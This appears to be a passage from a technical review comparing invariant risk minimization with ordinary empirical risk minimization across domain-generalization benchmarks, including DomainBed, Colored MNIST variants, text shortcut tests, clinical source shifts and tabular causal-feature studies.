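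### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, published the comparison as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, so their results were hard to compare. Their software, DomainBed, tested every method with the same network, 20 random hyperparameter settings and three repetitions. It covered seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS and camera-trap photographs, and held out each domain in turn as the unseen one.

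A developer also needs a rule for choosing among the 20 settings, and DomainBed compared three. The first tests each model on held-out images from the training domains, and the second tests it on a domain left out of training. The third uses images from the unseen domain, which a developer would not have in practice.

| Settings chosen on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
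|---|---|---|---|---|
| spare images from the training domains | 66.6% | 65.4% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| a left-out training domain | 63.2% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| images from the unseen domain | 68.7% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

ERM had the higher average accuracy under all three rules. With the first rule, most of the gap comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. Without DomainNet, the two averages differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. The gap therefore looks more like a problem with training on a large dataset than a general weakness of invariance, although this explanation doesn't help a developer who has a large dataset.

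The Colored MNIST columns show why the choice of settings matters. Their figures are averages over all three domains, including the two in which colour predicts the label well. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the unseen domain, IRM reached 58.5% in the domain with reversed colours and ERM reached 28.7%. When they used data from the training domains instead, both scored about 10% there. IRM can produce a model that ignores colour, but such a model is less accurate in the training domains, so choosing settings by training-domain accuracy rules it out.

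The second rule has a different problem on Colored MNIST, which has only two training domains. Leaving one out means training on the other alone, so IRM has no second domain to compare it with.

Results for IRM on Colored MNIST vary widely even outside DomainBed, so a single benchmark score partly reflects how the method was tuned. With the original colour probabilities, Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% accuracy in the reversed domain. Ahuja and colleagues reached 67.2% using validation on the training domains, but they allowed no penalty weight below 10,000, so validation could not switch the penalty off. In Zheng and Teng's experiments, two versions of IRM reached 15.2% and 42.8%, and ERM reached 28.3%.

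### Complexity as an explanation

Li and colleagues suspected that 20 settings and three repetitions were too few to tune a neural network reliably. Their linear classifiers avoid this problem because the result of training doesn't depend on a random starting point, and Li and colleagues could try 21 regularisation strengths spanning a factor of about a million. These classifiers did best on unseen domains with stronger regularisation.

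Under these conditions, leaving out whole domains was the better way to choose settings, the reverse of what DomainBed had found. Besides the gain at new camera-trap locations, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on PACS and 1.9 points on a set of pictures of car interiors. On the other three datasets, the difference was half a point or less in either direction. In at least one case, the feature extractor mattered more than the rule. Swapping it for a smaller one lowered accuracy at the camera traps by 8.3 points.

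Li and colleagues then trained small two-layer neural networks with ERM, IRM, V-REx and several other methods, using five random settings for each, and computed each network's complexity from its weights. Accuracy on unseen domains depended on complexity in much the same way for every method. Stopping ERM at different points in training produced a similar range of complexities and accuracies. They conclude that the methods in DomainBed differ mainly in how strongly they restrict complexity, and that this explains the methods' erratic results.

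This supports the complexity view for ordinary image benchmarks, but it is only a correlation. A more direct test would have held complexity fixed and changed the method. Complexity also can't fully explain the results on Colored MNIST. Colour is a simpler feature than digit shape, so restricting a model's complexity should make it rely more on colour.

### Four versions of Colored MNIST

If IRM's benefit depends on causal structure, it should appear and disappear as the structure changes. Ahuja and colleagues tested this with their four versions of Colored MNIST. In each version, colour went with a particular feature 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain, but the feature differed between versions.

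- **Covariate shift:** the true class of the digit. They coloured images at random and then kept mostly those whose colour matched the class. They flipped no labels, so the shape determines the label completely.
- **Anticausal:** the label after random flips, as in the original dataset.
- **Confounded:** whether the label had been flipped. Colour alone then reveals nothing about the digit, but a model that sees both colour and shape can undo most of the flips.
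- **Hybrid:** the label for 80% of images and the flip for the rest.

The next table gives the error in the test domain. The lowest possible error without using colour is 0% in the first version and 25% in the others.

| Version | ERM, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3% | 42.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Anticausal | 78.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
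| Confounded | 65.2% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

These results are the clearest evidence that the theory predicts where IRM helps. Under covariate shift, ERM learned to ignore colour because shape predicted the labels perfectly and colour did not. In the other three versions, colour gave information about the training labels that shape did not, so ERM used it.

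However, with 5,000 images IRM was at most about two points better than ERM in any of the last three versions, and a clear advantage appeared only at 10,000. Many real datasets have fewer examples than that for each pair of domains. In a regression version of the confounded case, by contrast, IRM's estimates were closer to the truth than ERM's with 50 examples (an error of 0.59 against 1.48), but the two methods were level with 2,000 because ERM's bias was small to begin with.

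Ahuja and colleagues use these results to explain the findings on DomainBed. Human annotators labelled most of the benchmark's images, so the data are probably close to covariate shift, where neither method should have an advantage. Another reason they give is that IRM needs the stable features to overlap between domains. If one domain has photographs of birds and another has sketches, even the right features may take such different values that little can be compared.

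### When training domains differ more

Zheng and Teng offer another explanation for ERM's good results: large differences between training domains bring it close to the invariant predictor. They tested this on Colored MNIST by changing the second training domain so that colour disagreed with the label 50% of the time instead of 20%.

| Colour disagrees with the label in | ERM, reversed domain | IRM, reversed domain | Greyscale model |
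|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% of training images | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| 10% and 50% of training images | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

(The IRM column gives the version that did better with the larger difference.)

ERM's accuracy rose by 21 points, but the experiment changed both the difference between the domains and how often colour agrees with the label on average. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first pair of domains and 70% in the second, while shape agrees 75% of the time. The drop in colour's average agreement could therefore have led ERM to rely on shape, regardless of the difference between the domains.

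Differences between domains affect ERM only through the average. Suppose colour disagreed with the label in 0% of images in one domain and 30% in the other. The domains would differ three times as much as in the original dataset, but pooling them would give the same mixture of images, with 15% disagreement, so ERM would learn the same thing.

The same objection applies to their regression experiment, where the noise in the spurious variable had variances from 1 to 3 in one dataset and from 1 to 30 in the other. ERM's weight on that variable should fall from about 0.33 in the first dataset to 0.06 in the second, but a single domain with a noise variance of 15.5 would have the same effect. Similarly, in the earlier example, two domains with a variance of 100 each would have the same effect as domains with variances of 1 and 199. ERM does better in these cases because the spurious feature is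 unreliable overall.

IRM does use the difference, and it outperformed ERM in the second row. ERM still relied on colour there. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the test images in the first training domain, ERM's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.6%, while IRM's fell from 63.8% to 53.9%. The experiment is better evidence that varied domains help IRM than that they make IRM unnecessary.

### Shortcuts in text

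Earlier tests of IRM on language had mixed results. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) recount in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on the WILDS benchmark. In a 2021 study of models that judge whether one sentence implies another, IRM helped little when the domains were natural genres of text. It did better when the researchers built domains that differed in how common a known bias was.

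Grunenwald and colleagues followed the second approach. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot summaries. They added a misleading cue to each task in three ways. In the first, they inserted a word tied to the label before common words such as "the", so that it matched the label 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and never in the test domain. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the cue. In the third, they kept mostly texts in which an existing feature matched the label.

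The table gives the accuracy in the test domain, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Origin of the cue | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selective sampling | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, though its accuracy in the training domains was 2 to 12 points lower. It did not always remove the cue's influence completely. On book reviews with a cue based on the label, its accuracy was 75.8% in the training domains and 67.2% in the test domain, whereas a fully invariant model would have had about the same accuracy in both. The film task is anticausal, since the genre shapes the summary, but the classes were balanced in every domain, as IRM's constraint requires for such problems.

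In a less artificial test, models classified biographies by profession, choosing between two, and gender was the cue. Gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one training domain, 80% in the other and nobody in the test domain. Over ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43.4% accuracy and IRM 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as professor and psychologist, because the text then contains fewer other clues to the profession. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

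The last test shows that enforcing invariance can lower accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues added Morgan Freeman's name mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. A strong IRM penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on test reviews with a misleading name, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews with no added name. IRM is therefore more accurate overall only if more than about 31% of reviews carry a misleading name, assuming the rest have no added name.

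All these experiments trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. This allows a clean comparison of the two objectives, but it also removes the risk that a flexible network could behave as if trained with ERM outside its training data. The results are therefore weak evidence about fully trained large language models.

### When the link between source and label changes

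*DeconDTN-Toolkit* tests a kind of shift that is common in medicine. Suppose a model looks for mentions of drug abuse in notes from two hospitals, and most of the notes from one hospital are about patients with a known drug problem. The model may learn to treat that hospital's abbreviations as a sign of drug abuse. It will then overestimate drug abuse once the hospital starts sending ordinary notes.

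In the training data, positive labels were about four times as likely in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. Each method was tested with 16 random settings and five repetitions. The measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of source and label.

| Method | Drug abuse in notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
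| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| ERM on balanced data | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The method in the last row discards training examples until both sources have the same proportion of positive labels, then trains as usual. It beat all the specialised methods on average. IRM's gain over ERM was within the variation between repetitions.

This result is weaker evidence against invariance than it first seems. The spurious relation did reverse, but the design also breaks IRM's main assumption. If half of all labels are positive and the sources are equally large, about 20% of labels are positive in one source and 80% in the other. No single classifier is then optimal for both, as with the clinics that had different disease rates. Discarding examples removes this problem.

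For anticausal problems, Wang and Veitch recommended this kind of balancing before applying IRM's constraint. The experiment suggests that balancing alone can provide much of the benefit when the developer knows which source and which labels to balance. Running IRM on the balanced data as well would make the experiment more informative about IRM.

### Drilling, shopping and survey data

Results are more mixed on naturally occurring domains. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predicted a damaging vibration in which a drill bit repeatedly sticks and then spins too fast. Sensors near the bit are expensive, so the model used one-minute sequences of surface measurements. Each well was a domain, with its own rock, trajectory and equipment, and the test wells were not used in training.

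IRM improved on the baseline by 8%. An adversarial method, which trains the features so that a second network can't predict which well they came from, improved on it by 10%. The detection rate for severe vibrations, which matter most to the operator, rose from the baseline's 20% to 60%. These are real gains on unseen domains, but it is not clear that they come from anything causal, because the adversarial method did slightly better than IRM by matching feature distributions, with no rule against using effects of the label.

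In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used shoppers' actions as domains, such as viewing an item, adding it to a cart and buying it. Their recommender predicts purchases and includes V-REx's penalty on differences in risk, which they preferred to IRMv1 after comparing the two. On three shopping datasets, removing the penalty lowered the share of users whose next purchase was among the top ten suggestions by a relative 6% to 12%.

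However, purchases were also one of the training domains, and the test concerned the same users. The result therefore supports using the penalty to combine noisy signals, but it is only weak evidence about unseen domains. The penalty also did not protect the model from a useless domain. On one dataset, only 0.12% of purchases had a matching cart entry, and dropping the cart data raised the share of successful suggestions by 22%. The penalty requires the model to perform equally well on every kind of behaviour, including the uninformative ones.

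The most direct test of causal features is *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) by Nastl and Hardt. They assembled 16 prediction tasks, each with several domains, from tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that plausibly cause the outcome and compared models that used only those features with models that used all the features.

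The models with all the features were more accurate than the causal models in both the training domains and the new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. Methods designed to find invariant predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

These results are strong evidence against the practical advice to drop non-causal features by default, but weaker evidence against the theorems, which concern the largest risk over a set that includes extreme interventions. Nobody had set the effects of the outcome to extreme values in these datasets, so those effects probably remained useful for predicting it. Survey data also rarely record all the causes of something like employment, and a causal model loses its stability if an unrecorded cause varies between domains.

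### What a null result can show

Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that most popular benchmarks cannot detect the benefit of removing spurious features. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in the test domain, and the relation is often nearly linear. If relying on spurious features reduced accuracy in the test domain, the models that used them most would do better in training but worse in the test, as ERM did on the original Colored MNIST.

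This is a good reason not to treat DomainBed as a refutation of IRM. The theorems are conditional, and a dataset that doesn't meet their conditions can't contradict them. But if researchers accept only benchmarks where a spurious relation reverses, they will mostly test IRM on problems built to suit it, as in the text experiments, and learn little about how common such problems are. Popular benchmarks don't show this either, because people chose their domains for convenience.

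The DeconDTN experiments pass the test of Salaudeen and colleagues, since performance under the original shift poorly predicted performance after the shift reversed. IRM still gained almost nothing. Passing the test is therefore not enough to make a benchmark fair to IRM, which also requires the label's relation to the stable features to be the same in every domain.

The small number of domains limits what any of these comparisons can establish. A dataset like PACS allows four tests, one for each held-out style. If two methods were equally good and the four results independent, one or the other would win all four tests by luck one time in eight, however many pictures each style contained.

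For the same reason, ERM's good benchmark results do not confirm the complexity bounds. The benchmark domains were not drawn at random from any distribution. With three training domains, the domain sampling term in the bound of Li and colleagues is also about 2.35 at 90% confidence, while the loss can't exceed 1, so the bound would have held even if ERM had failed completely on PACS.
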